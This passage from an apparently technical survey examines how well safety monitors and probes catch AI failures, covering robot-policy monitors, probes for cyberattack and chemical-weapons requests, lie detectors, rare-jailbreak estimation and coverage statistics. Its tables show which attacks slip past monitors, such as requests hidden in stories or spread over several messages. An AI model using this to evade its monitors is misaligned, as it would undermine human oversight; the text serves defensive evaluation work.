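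Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used an additive score to monitor robot arms. The policies take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The team trained SAEs on each policy's activations and listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature fired, and they counted the name as valid only if this also held on new attempts. They required much less sensitivity, since a feature had to fire in only 5% of the cases where its concept was true.

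For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a score, and an alarm sounds when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row. The monitor explains the alarm by listing the concepts that raised the score most. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is on but the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy probably commanded the gripper to close too early.

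The team compared this monitor with an opaque one that used all the activations. In simulated tasks with a policy called π0.5, the named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. The opaque monitor caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%. Its typical alarm came 25 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 for the named features. Using readable features therefore did not reduce performance here, but the failures may have been unusually alike, because the policy was so reliable that the team had to move and rotate objects to make it fail in 30% of attempts. With another policy, OpenVLA, the two monitors performed about equally well.

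On a physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. The best version also used a tree and separate scores for different parts of the planned movement. When the robot had to stack two cups inside a third, this version caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. The first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise, so they contributed nothing to the sum over causes.

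The explanations were also less informative than one might expect from the named features. A language model diagnosing failures from the monitor's record named the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple mechanical rule did about as well from the same record, which suggests that the list of concepts was too short to tell the types apart.

To represent a mismatch, a score needs terms that multiply features together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such terms to an ordinary probe. The first stage is the usual weighted sum of activations. The second adds products of two activations, the third adds products of three, and so on up to five. The team trains the stages in order and leaves earlier ones unchanged, so the detector can stop at any stage. After each stage, it stops if the probability of harm is close to 0 or 1, and otherwise adds the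 next set of terms.

On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, this saved most of the extra computation without losing much accuracy. But the extra terms helped only slightly. Across four language models, the full detector's F1 score on the test prompts was between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's. Both scored about 10 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, so the choice of test data mattered much more than the extra terms. For some categories of harm and some models, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the average may hide a real benefit for particular categories.

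The extra terms don't make the detector readable. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the pairs of activations that contributed most added 0.005 each. This breakdown is exact, but the activations have no names, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations mean little to a person. They suggest using products of SAE features instead. That might reveal a mismatch such as the robot's grip if both features fire reliably.

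### Detectors in series and in parallel

An operator doesn't have to choose only one detector. Two detectors work in series if the second sees only the cases that the first passes on. Suppose the first stage passes on 70% of failures and the second flags 95% of the failures it receives. Together they catch

0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%

Even a perfect second stage would raise combined coverage to only 70%, because the first stage filters out the other 30% of failures. Improving the first stage so that it passed on 99% of failures would raise combined coverage to about 94%.

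A first stage should therefore have a low threshold. Its false alarms only create work for the second stage, without reaching a person or blocking a user. Suppose it flags 10% of harmless runs, or about 100,000 in a million, and the second stage flags 0.1% of those. Reviewers then see about 100 false alarms. In practice there will probably be more, because the harmless runs that the first stage flags tend to be the ones that look most like failures.

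This also limits how a readable screen can save computing time. A rule on tool calls takes almost no compute, so it could select which transcripts a compute-intensive language model reads. If the rule flags 60% of failures, the combined system can catch at most 60%, because the language model never reads the rest.

Two detectors work in parallel if both see every case and a failure counts as caught when either flags it. If one catches 70% of failures and the other catches 80%, their combined coverage depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a failure is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%, so together they catch 94%. If the weaker detector also misses every failure that the better one misses, it adds nothing and the total stays at 80%.

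It is risky to assume that two detectors miss failures independently, because a failure that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Finding their combined coverage therefore requires testing both on the same failures. In the invented table of 100 failures, the readable screen caught 60 and the opaque detector caught 75. If their misses were independent, together they would be expected to catch 90, but 20 failures escaped both, so they caught 80.

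Running two detectors in parallel can also raise more false alarms. If each flags 0.1% of harmless runs, together they may flag up to 0.2%. If the reviewers can't handle that many, both thresholds have to go up, which lowers coverage. A builder should therefore compare the pair with each single detector at the same total false-alarm rate. A readable clause is most useful in parallel if it raises very few false alarms and catches failures from a cause that the opaque detector misses.

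### What routing gains in practice

The first stage can settle high-confidence cases itself and send uncertain ones to a stronger model, instead of passing on only suspicious cases. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with probes for high-stakes conversations. Alone, the probes used about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither would be adequate alone if every flag affected a user. The probes did much better at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which are often acceptable in a first stage.

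To build the combined system, the team ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, sending 40% of the conversations gave the same average AUC as sending all of them. Even models that did worse than the probe improved the result, so their mistakes must have been partly different from the probe's. No combination did better than the strongest language model on its own, so the benefit in that case was a similar result with less computation.

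To work for rare failures, the method would have to send the stronger model the conversations around the probe's actual threshold instead of the middle 40% of the ranking. Half of the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, so the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations was in the middle of the ranking. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, most of the harmful ones should be near the top, and the middle is full of ordinary conversations. Sending the middle 40% to a stronger model would then waste almost all of the computation.

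Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set the two limits directly. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt that scores below the lower limit counts as harmless, and one that scores above the upper limit counts as an attack. A language model judges the prompts in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. A combination can also do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its running cost. However, the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

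The error in this comparison is a weighted average of misses and several kinds of false alarm, with false alarms on everyday prompts weighted heavily. It was 2.0% for Flash and 2.6% for the probe the team selected. The miss rates alone are much higher and vary with the type of attack.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
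| Requests spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a language model hid in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is better on very long prompts and known jailbreaks, while Flash is better on conversations and stories, which is why combining them can help. The choice of probe also matters. An ordinary linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the attacks in very long prompts, probably because a short request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. An operator who replaced a readable rule with that probe would lose readability and miss almost all of these attacks.

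Routing can correct the probe's mistakes only on prompts whose scores fall in the uncertain range. If an attack hidden in a story scores below the lower limit, Flash never receives it, even if Flash would have classified it correctly. Kramár and colleagues could count such misses because they had labelled attacks of every type. To find them in live traffic, an operator would have to send Flash some of the prompts that score below the lower limit.

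## Estimating missed failures when failures are few

In live traffic, an operator usually learns the true outcome only for the cases the screen flags, and all the misses are among the unflagged cases.

### What reviewing flagged cases leaves out

Suppose a screen flags 10,089 runs out of a million, and reviewers find 90 failures among them. Those could be 90% of 100 failures or 9% of 1,000, and the flagged runs would look the same either way. The reviewers know only about failures the screen caught, so it catches 100% of known failures no matter how many it misses.

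Statisticians who study medical tests call this verification bias. It is usually less extreme, because a few misses come to light in other ways, for example when a user complains. Let *c* be the true coverage and *v* the share of missed failures that somebody reports. Then

apparent coverage = *c* / (*c* + *v*(1 − *c*))

If the screen catches half of the failures and people report a tenth of the rest, its apparent coverage is 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%. Reports are also a poor sample of the misses, because a user who asked for help with a weapon and got it has no reason to report it.

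The bias can carry over into the next version of the screen. If the builder retrains it on reviewed flags and treats all passed runs as harmless, the failures that the old screen missed will be labelled as harmless in the training data.

Choosing the threshold on the test cases also makes coverage look too high. Suppose a builder has 20 known failures and sets the threshold just below their lowest score. Coverage of those 20 is then guaranteed to be 100%. A new failure from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below all the others. Coverage of new failures therefore averages 95%. With only five known failures, it would average 83%.

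Using the test cases to choose the feature can distort the estimate more. Suppose 1,000 candidate features each fire independently on a random half of all failures. With 20 test failures, there is about a 72% chance that at least one feature fires on 17 or more, for an apparent coverage of at least 85%. Real features overlap, so the effect is smaller, but the only reliable protection is to set some failures aside and not look at them until the rule is final.

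### How many failures a coverage figure needs

Suppose the builder has *n* failures that are a random sample of all failures and played no part in building the screen. If the screen's true coverage is *c*, the number it catches follows a binomial distribution. The exact lower limit for coverage, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value of *c* at which the screen would catch as many as it did, or more, only 5% of the time. If it caught *k* of the *n* failures, that value solves

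Σ C(*n*, *i*) *c*ⁱ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* from *k* to *n*

When the screen misses none, only one term is left, *c*ⁿ = 0.05, so the limit is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. If the screen catches 20 failures out of 20, the limit is 0.861. The builder can claim only that the screen catches at least 86% of failures, because a screen that catches 86% will catch 20 in a row about one time in 20.

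The same formula gives the number of failures needed to show a given coverage. Each miss raises it.

| Coverage to show | Failures needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If one run in 10,000 fails, someone has to label about 590,000 random runs to get 59 failures, and about 3 million to get 299. At a minute per run, labeling 590,000 runs would take one full-time reviewer about five years. Most builders therefore test on failures collected in other ways, such as by attacking the system themselves. The formula still works, but it accounts only for random sampling error, not for any difference between the collected failures and those that occur in use.

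Confidence intervals for a screen's coverage are wide even with 100 known failures. If a screen catches 90 of them, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 82% to 95%. The "keys" feature in the GPT-2 audit fired on 42 of 61 failures, which gives an interval of roughly 56% to 80%. That interval doesn't account for Moghadasi and Ghaderi having picked the feature using the same prompts. The limit on misses that Chen and colleagues proved for their coding-agent monitor also depends on how many labelled failures were available to learn from.

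Results for a single cause are even less certain. If five of the 20 test failures have the same cause and the screen catches all five, its coverage of that cause could be as low as 55%. If a rarer cause accounts for 5% of failures, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including no failures from that cause, so a screen that catches all 20 could still miss every failure from that cause.

### Failures that come in clusters

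The binomial formula assumes that each failure is an independent test of the screen. But suppose the 20 failures come from four incidents, and in each incident an agent made the same mistake in five nearly identical runs. The screen will tend to catch all five or miss all five. If it always does, the builder has four independent tests instead of 20, and the lower limit for coverage falls from 86% to 47%.

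Jiang and colleagues measured this effect in their study of rare diseases. One of their systems compares a patient's symptoms with published disease profiles and endorses its first suggestion only for the 10% of patients for whom its confidence is highest. They estimated that it would take about 2,660 endorsed cases, and therefore about 26,600 patients, to certify with 90% confidence that at most 20% of those endorsements are wrong.

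Certifying a limit of 30% would take only about 50 endorsed cases. The difference is probably this large because 19% of the system's endorsements were wrong. Telling 19% from 20% takes thousands of cases, while telling it from 30% takes only dozens. The same applies to coverage. If a screen catches 81% of failures, showing that it catches at least 80% would take thousands of failures, but showing at least 70% would take far fewer.

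The figure of 26,600 assumes that patients are independent, but the system tends to be right about most patients with a given disease or wrong about most of them. The usual correction is to divide the number of cases by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

Jiang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.55 between cases of the same disease and a design effect of 2.91. Their roughly 940 cases, spread over 207 diseases, therefore carried about as much information as 322 independent cases, or 268 by a second estimate. If the same design effect applied to the certification, it would need about 77,000 patients instead of 26,600.

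When a certification method that allows for clusters was tested on diseases not in its sample, the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setting. A larger sample of familiar diseases would not necessarily fix this, because the failures are of a new kind.

The builder of a screen should therefore count incidents instead of runs. All the runs from one incident should also stay on the same side of the split between training and testing. Otherwise the builder tests the screen on near-copies of the failures used to build it.

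### A random check of the passed cases

The direct way to look for misses is to review a random sample of the runs that the screen passed. Lawyers do this when software has sorted millions of documents for a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. They read a random sample of the documents marked irrelevant and calculate the share that is actually relevant, which they call elusion.

Suppose the screen passed 990,000 runs, and reviewers check 3,000 of them and find no failures. When a sample of *m* runs contains no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), which is close to 3/*m*. Here that is about 0.1%, so the screen may have missed up to about 990 failures.

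A sample of 3,000 passed runs with no failures is hardly useful if the operator expected only about 100 failures in total. If the screen caught none of them, the sample would contain 0.3 failures on average and would have a 74% chance of containing none. If the screen missed only 10, that chance would be 97%, so a clean sample is likely whether the screen catches 90% of the failures or none.

The effect on coverage depends on how many failures the reviewers found among the flagged runs. If they found 90, and up to 990 more could be among the passed runs, coverage could be as low as 90 / 1,080, or 8%. The elusion test works well for lawyers because the documents they look for are fairly common. In a lawsuit with about 10,000 relevant documents in a million, if the software had found 9,000 of them, the same sample would show coverage of at least 9,000 / 9,990, or 90%.

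To show that fewer than 10 failures remain among the 990,000 passed runs, reviewers would need to check a sample of about 256,000, or a quarter of them, and find no failures. A language model could read that many, but the result would leave out any failures it didn't recognise.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort if they look where misses are likely. Suppose the screen missed 40 failures. The 10,000 passed runs that score just below the threshold contain 30 of them, and the other 980,000 contain 10. The reviewers sample 2,000 runs from the first group and 1,000 from the second.

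They chose one run in five from the first group, so each failure they find there counts as five. This weighting corrects for sampling the first group more heavily. On average they find six failures in that group, which gives the correct estimate of 30. But finding six would be compatible with roughly 11 to 65 failures in the group.

| | 3,000 runs spread evenly | 2,000 near the threshold, 1,000 elsewhere |
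|---|---|---|
| Failures that reviewers find, on average | 0.12 | 6 |
| Misses that a clean sample still allows | 990 among all passed runs | 2,900 among runs far from the threshold |

In the second row, fewer runs are sampled far from the threshold, so the limit on misses there is about three times as high as with the even sample. Each sampled run in that group represents 980 runs. About 99 times in 100, the reviewers find no failure there and estimate about 30 misses in total, but about once in 100 times they find one and estimate about 1,010. The estimates average the correct 40 over many repetitions, but a single estimate will usually be about 30, which leaves out the misses far from the threshold.

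This method therefore works best when most misses score just below the threshold, as they did in Dash's grid worlds. In the GPT-2 audit, the missed failures had the same score as nearly all the successes, so there was no group of near misses to sample. A screen built for one cause will often score failures from other causes far below the threshold.

A second detector can help in that situation, because it may miss different failures. In the invented comparison of 100 failures, the readable screen passed 40, and the opaque detector flagged 20 of those at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a stream of a million runs, reviewers could find those 20 by checking about 1,000 runs that the opaque detector flags and the readable screen passes. The other 20 would remain among the runs that both detectors passed. Reviewers should still sample a few of those runs, because the estimate would leave out any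 failures in a group they never sampled.

### Estimating the total with subset simulation

Reviewers can count the failures that a screen catches. If a builder could also estimate the total number of failures, subtracting the caught failures would give an estimate of how many the screen missed, without anyone having to find the individual misses. In a simulator, or with a language model that can answer generated prompts, the builder can look for failures beyond those in the logs.

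Plain random sampling needs many cases to estimate a small failure probability. If failures have probability *P* and the builder draws *n* cases, the typical relative error is about 1/√(*nP*), so an error of 10% requires 100/*P* cases. For a probability of one in 100,000, that is 10 million cases. Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail, splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones, but it needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure.

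1. Draw, say, 20,000 cases at random and score them.
2. Find the score that only the top 10% exceed, and keep those 2,000 cases.
3. Make small random changes to the cases that are left. Accept the changed versions only if they stay above that score, and by a rule that keeps common cases common and unusual ones unusual. Continue until there are 20,000 cases again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next cut-off would reach the score that counts as failure. Then count the share of current cases that fail, and multiply it by 10% for each earlier round.

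A probability of one in 100,000 is five factors of 10%, so the whole chain takes about 100,000 cases instead of 10 million.

The difficulty is to find a suitable score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. It represents each case by a neural network's activations and scores how close the case lies to the known failures, for example by its position along a line from the average normal case to the average failure. The first test estimated how often small changes to an image of a handwritten digit alter a classifier's answer. A million random changes per image gave a reference value that averaged 0.403%. The best versions of SCARCE averaged between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an established form of subset simulation with a hand-made score averaged 0.964%. These failures were not very rare, and SCARCE used 660,000 to 715,000 queries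 per image, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method is accurate than that it saves queries.

A learned score can also lead the search away from some failures. If a second cause produces failures that look nothing like the labelled ones, their near neighbours may have ordinary scores, and step 2 would then discard most of those neighbours in the first round.

More samples don't make up for a poor score. Wang and colleagues tried a distance score that had worked well on digits on jailbreaks of a language model. Its estimates were about 0.7 times the reference value, and that ratio didn't improve when they raised the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000.

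### A correction that needs the coverage

For jailbreaks, no available score reached its highest values exactly on the failures. Wang and colleagues therefore used subset simulation to estimate how often the score exceeds a threshold, which is the probability of a flag, and then converted that into a probability of failure. The conversion follows from writing the probability that a case is both flagged and a failure in two ways:

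flag probability × precision = failure probability × coverage

Dividing by coverage gives

failure probability = flag probability × precision / coverage

The screen that flags 10,089 runs in a million has a precision of 0.892% and a coverage of 90%, so the estimated failure rate is 0.010089 × 0.00892 / 0.90, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

A builder can't learn the coverage from this formula alone, because coverage is one of its inputs. Reviewing the flagged runs gives only the numerator, 90 failures per million runs. The estimated total is then 100 failures per million if coverage is 90%, 180 if it is 50%, and 900 if it is 10%. A good estimate of the total therefore requires a good separate measurement of coverage. If an independent test on 20 failures had shown a coverage of at least 86%, for example, the total would be at most about 105 per million.

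Wang and colleagues measured precision and coverage on labelled conversations in which one language model, the attacker, kept rewriting its requests to get harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A third model judged whether the attacker had succeeded. The researchers assumed that between one user in 10 and one in 1,000 is such an attacker. With the best score, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average.

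That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. They also came from the same kind of labelled data as the correction, so the identity alone makes close agreement likely. The test also didn't require finding rare failures, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time and the failures became rare only when the researchers multiplied by the assumed share of attackers.

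The correction failed when Wang and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks made by a different method, which adds strings of tokens found by an automated search. With one attacker per 1,000 users, the old correction gave estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 times the true value for two scores, so an operator would have believed jailbreaks were about 40% rarer than they were. After the team measured precision and coverage again on the new attacks, the estimates were within 4% of the true value. This required labelled examples of the new attacks, which an operator facing an unfamiliar attack doesn't have.

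Precision can also distort the estimate, because it changes with the share of attackers. With one attacker per 1,000 users, harmless conversations outnumber attacks by about a thousand to one. If harmless conversations cross the threshold only a thousandth as often as attacks do, and the correction doesn't account for these false positives, the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that limits overestimates. Under certain assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true probability, even if the builder stops the chain early. This is of limited use for safety, because an operator worried about missed failures needs protection against underestimates, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

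### Earlier estimates of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate these probabilities without a screen. They studied very small models, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often each model would rank one particular token first when given random sequences of tokens. To measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they ran about 4 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

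The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which works like the heavier sampling near the threshold. The program draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, and gives each hit a smaller weight to compensate. If an input is 1,000 times as likely in the new distribution as in the original one, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero if the program finds no input that triggers the output.

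Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't require observing the target output. It records the model's final activations on many inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. Tens of thousands of inputs yield billions of artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could be useful where no search can find an input that produces the target. They give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. It is practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular hash, even though the probability of that hash is easy to calculate.

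Recombining the parts is valid only if they are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that in practice it mostly leads to overestimates. The paper replaces it with a close relative of subset simulation that works on the model's activations. On the same small models, the new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is also safer for a screen. If the screen caught 50 of 100 failures, an estimated total of 60 would imply a coverage of 83%, while an estimate of 150 would imply 33% and give the builder a reason to look further.

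Parulekar and Liu also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Nobody would know those probabilities for a deployed system. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a harmful failure usually involves a long answer or many actions instead of a single token. Real prompts also aren't random sequences of independent tokens.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues worked with full-size models from Anthropic. A model may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once, so each prompt has its own probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour. A test can measure small values of *p* even if none of the answers was harmful. The team converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten prompts with the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the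 share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line at the highest scores. They fitted that line and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tried, including tests with only 100 prompts, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for users who ask differently.

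An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable for deciding whether a harmful answer is likely to appear at all once millions of people use a model, but it is too large for measuring coverage. If a screen caught 90 failures and the true total is 100, an estimate within a factor of ten could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Any total below 90 is impossible, because reviewers have already found that many, but an estimate of 1,000 would put coverage at 9% when it is actually 90%.

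### Training on one to ten failures

When failures are few, any used for training are unavailable for testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a paper from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, studied how few failures a builder can train on. They trained probes to recognise spam in the activations of Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in those of the larger Llama 3.3 70B, using as few as one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) per probe. They asked whether to add an equal number of negative examples or all the available ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

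Using all of them helped. The table gives the average gain for the five probes with the highest AUC, with coverage measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Task and number of positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Honesty, 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Spam, 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Honesty, 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

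Harmless runs are plentiful, so an operator can easily follow this advice and add more negative examples. But doing so may not help with failures that differ from the training examples. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email-spam probes on text messages, the extra negative examples lowered coverage by 3.1 points for probes trained on one to ten positives, and by 5.9 points for those trained on 50 to 150.

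They also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of positives this way improved performance about as much as doubling it with real spam. Performance fell when the number of positives was increased to ten or twenty times the original, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style. Some of the artificial messages were also very similar. Artificial failures are even less suitable for testing than for training, because they can't show how the screen handles kinds of failure that the language model didn't generate.

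Both tasks were easier than looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour. Spam is a familiar concept to a language model, and the researchers kept only cases in which the model knew the right answer. Their test sets were also half positive, so they could measure coverage on far more examples than they had trained on. An operator who has found only ten failures can't do that. If all ten go into training, none are left for an independent test. If five go into testing and the probe catches all five, the operator can claim coverage of at least 55%.

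A builder can avoid this choice by writing a readable rule from an understanding of the cause instead of fitting it to failures. For example, Dash's proof that an agent can't reach a goal with zero local support doesn't depend on any observed failure. The builder can then use every known failure for testing, and catching ten out of ten would support a coverage of at least 74%.

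## Testing a screen under changed conditions

A screen that catches ten failures out of ten has at least 74% coverage, but only for failures from the same source as those ten. Operators keep using a screen as conditions change, so they also need to know how it performs on cases unlike those in the test.

### Why a good interval does not carry over

A confidence interval doesn't account for changes in the inputs, the model or the mix of causes. If a new group of users phrases requests differently, a feature may stop firing on them. If developers retrain the model, the same concept may correspond to different activations, so an SAE feature, which is a direction in the old activations, may no longer match it. The causes of failure can also become more or less common while the rule works exactly as before on each of them, as in this invented example.

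| Cause | Chance that the screen flags it | Share of failures in spring | Share of failures in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| **Coverage** | | **79.0%** | **48.5%** |

Suppose the builder tests the screen on 100 failures in spring and it flags 79, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 87% for its coverage. By autumn the developers have fixed many of the A failures, and a new tool has made C failures more common. Coverage is now far below the interval, although nobody has changed the rule or its threshold. A larger test in spring would have made the interval more misleading by narrowing it to between 78% and 80% with 10,000 failures.

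A builder who measures coverage separately for each cause can recalculate total coverage whenever the causes' shares of failures change. If nearly all failures came from C, total coverage would approach 5%, the lowest figure in the column. But this works only for known causes, and only while the screen's chance of flagging a failure from each cause stays the same.

### New seeds, real data and new models

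The easiest test is to repeat the work with new random seeds. The builder generates the test cases again, retrains the learned system if it is small enough, and refits the screen each time. If a different feature ranks first, as happened in the GPT-2 audit, the builder should doubt the explanation behind the rule even if coverage hardly changes. But new seeds don't change where the cases come from, so a screen that passes may still fail with new users or new causes.

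The next test replaces synthetic cases with real ones while the builder keeps the rule and threshold fixed. If coverage drops on real failures, the screen probably relied on something peculiar to the synthetic ones, as Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers relied on academic formatting phrases.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect chemical-weapons requests, using synthetic queries, and tested them on attacks from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. It compared the same attacks with several collections of harmless text. The scores below are for the paper's own probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Each is roughly an average of coverage at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with equal weight on the ranges below and above 1%.

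| Harmless cases in the test | Score |
|---|---|
| School and college science questions (MMLU) | 99.9% |
| Ordinary conversations, not about chemistry | 87.6% |
| Harder science questions (GPQA) | 81.2% |
| Real users' harmless questions about chemistry | 68.0% |

A builder who had tested the probe only on the exam questions in the first row would have thought it nearly perfect. The scores also slightly overstate how well the probe would work in practice, because each row has its own thresholds and an operator has to choose one threshold for everybody.

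A third test applies the screen to a new version of the model. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to read five simple ciphers, such as one that swaps neighbouring letters, and then applied a probe trained on the original model. On enciphered text, the probe's AUC was between 61% and 64% with the original model, which couldn't read the ciphers, and between 97% and 99% with the fine-tuned ones. The probe still worked after this amount of extra training. But AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the old threshold would still give the same false-alarm rate. A successor trained from scratch has entirely different activations, so a probe or SAE rule would need refitting.

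Screens that use only a model's answers are easier to apply to other models. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and classifies the answers. The researchers trained it on lies by GPT-3.5 and report that it also worked, without retraining, on other models such as LLaMA-1.

### Holding out a whole cause

None of these tests shows how the screen would handle a cause that nobody has seen, but a builder can use the known causes to simulate that situation.

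1. Sort the known failures by cause.
2. Remove every failure from one cause before choosing features, fitting the rule or setting the threshold, and leave none of them in the data as supposedly harmless cases.
3. Build the screen from the remaining failures, at the usual false-alarm rate, and count how many of the removed failures it flags.
4. Put them back and repeat with the next cause.

Suppose a screen's builder has 100 known failures from three causes. For comparison, the builder also runs an ordinary test that removes a random fifth of the failures at a time, so the fitting data still includes every cause.

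| Cause | Known failures | Flagged in the ordinary test | Flagged with the whole cause held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| **All** | **100** | **92** | **34** |

The ordinary test gives a coverage of 92%, and the held-out-cause test gives 34%. If a share *u* of future failures comes from new causes, and these differ from the known causes about as much as A, B and C differ from one another, then

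coverage = 0.92 × (1 − *u*) + 0.34 × *u*

With a fifth of failures from new causes, coverage would be about 80%, and with half it would be 63%.

The 34% figure is very uncertain. Although it rests on 100 failures, they give only three trials of how the screen handles a new cause, one per cause, with results of 60%, 10% and 5%. Part of the drop may come from having less data, because holding out A removes half of the failures. The builder can check this by removing 50 random failures instead and measuring how much coverage falls. The result also depends on how the builder groups the failures. If A and B are really two versions of the same mistake, the screen will look better at catching new causes than it is.

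*Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (Dória and Campos, 2026) offers a comparison from ordinary software. It uses a dataset in which researchers deliberately introduced programming errors into Linux while recording 371 measurements every second. The 42 failed runs were classed as memory, CPU, kernel, crash or hang failures. Dória and Campos extracted if-then rules for each type from shallow decision trees and audited them on the full set of runs. Only the memory rules fired, with a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.26. Because memory failures were 16 of the 42, the rules correctly identified only about a quarter of all failures. The rules for CPU, kernel and hang failures had looked stable during training, and no stable rule emerged for crashes. Conditions did not change between training and audit, so the result is more evidence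 of the risk of fitting rules to a handful of failures than a test on unfamiliar data.

Dória and Campos's main detector added up how far selected measurements strayed from normal instead of applying a set of rules, and it did much better. After training on work that mostly used the processor, it caught 41 of 45 failures in work that mostly used the disk and 47 of 50 in work that mostly used memory, with false-alarm rates below 1%. They kept the features and weights fixed but reset the threshold for each kind of work using only healthy runs, so an operator can do the same without finding new failures.

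Dória and Campos also held out each type of failure in turn and asked a classifier to name it. The classifier got 0 of 42 right, which was unavoidable because it can't give an answer that was missing from its training data. For a screen, it matters more whether the detector would still have raised an alarm on the missing type, which is a separate task from naming it. They suggest that it might, since failures of different types shared some signs of stress.

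### Robot features that change meaning

A builder can hold out a task just as they would a cause. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, show why this matters for robots. They ran the robot policy OpenVLA on ten simulated household tasks, 50 times each, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on its activations. For each feature, they looked at the 30 attempts in which it was most active.

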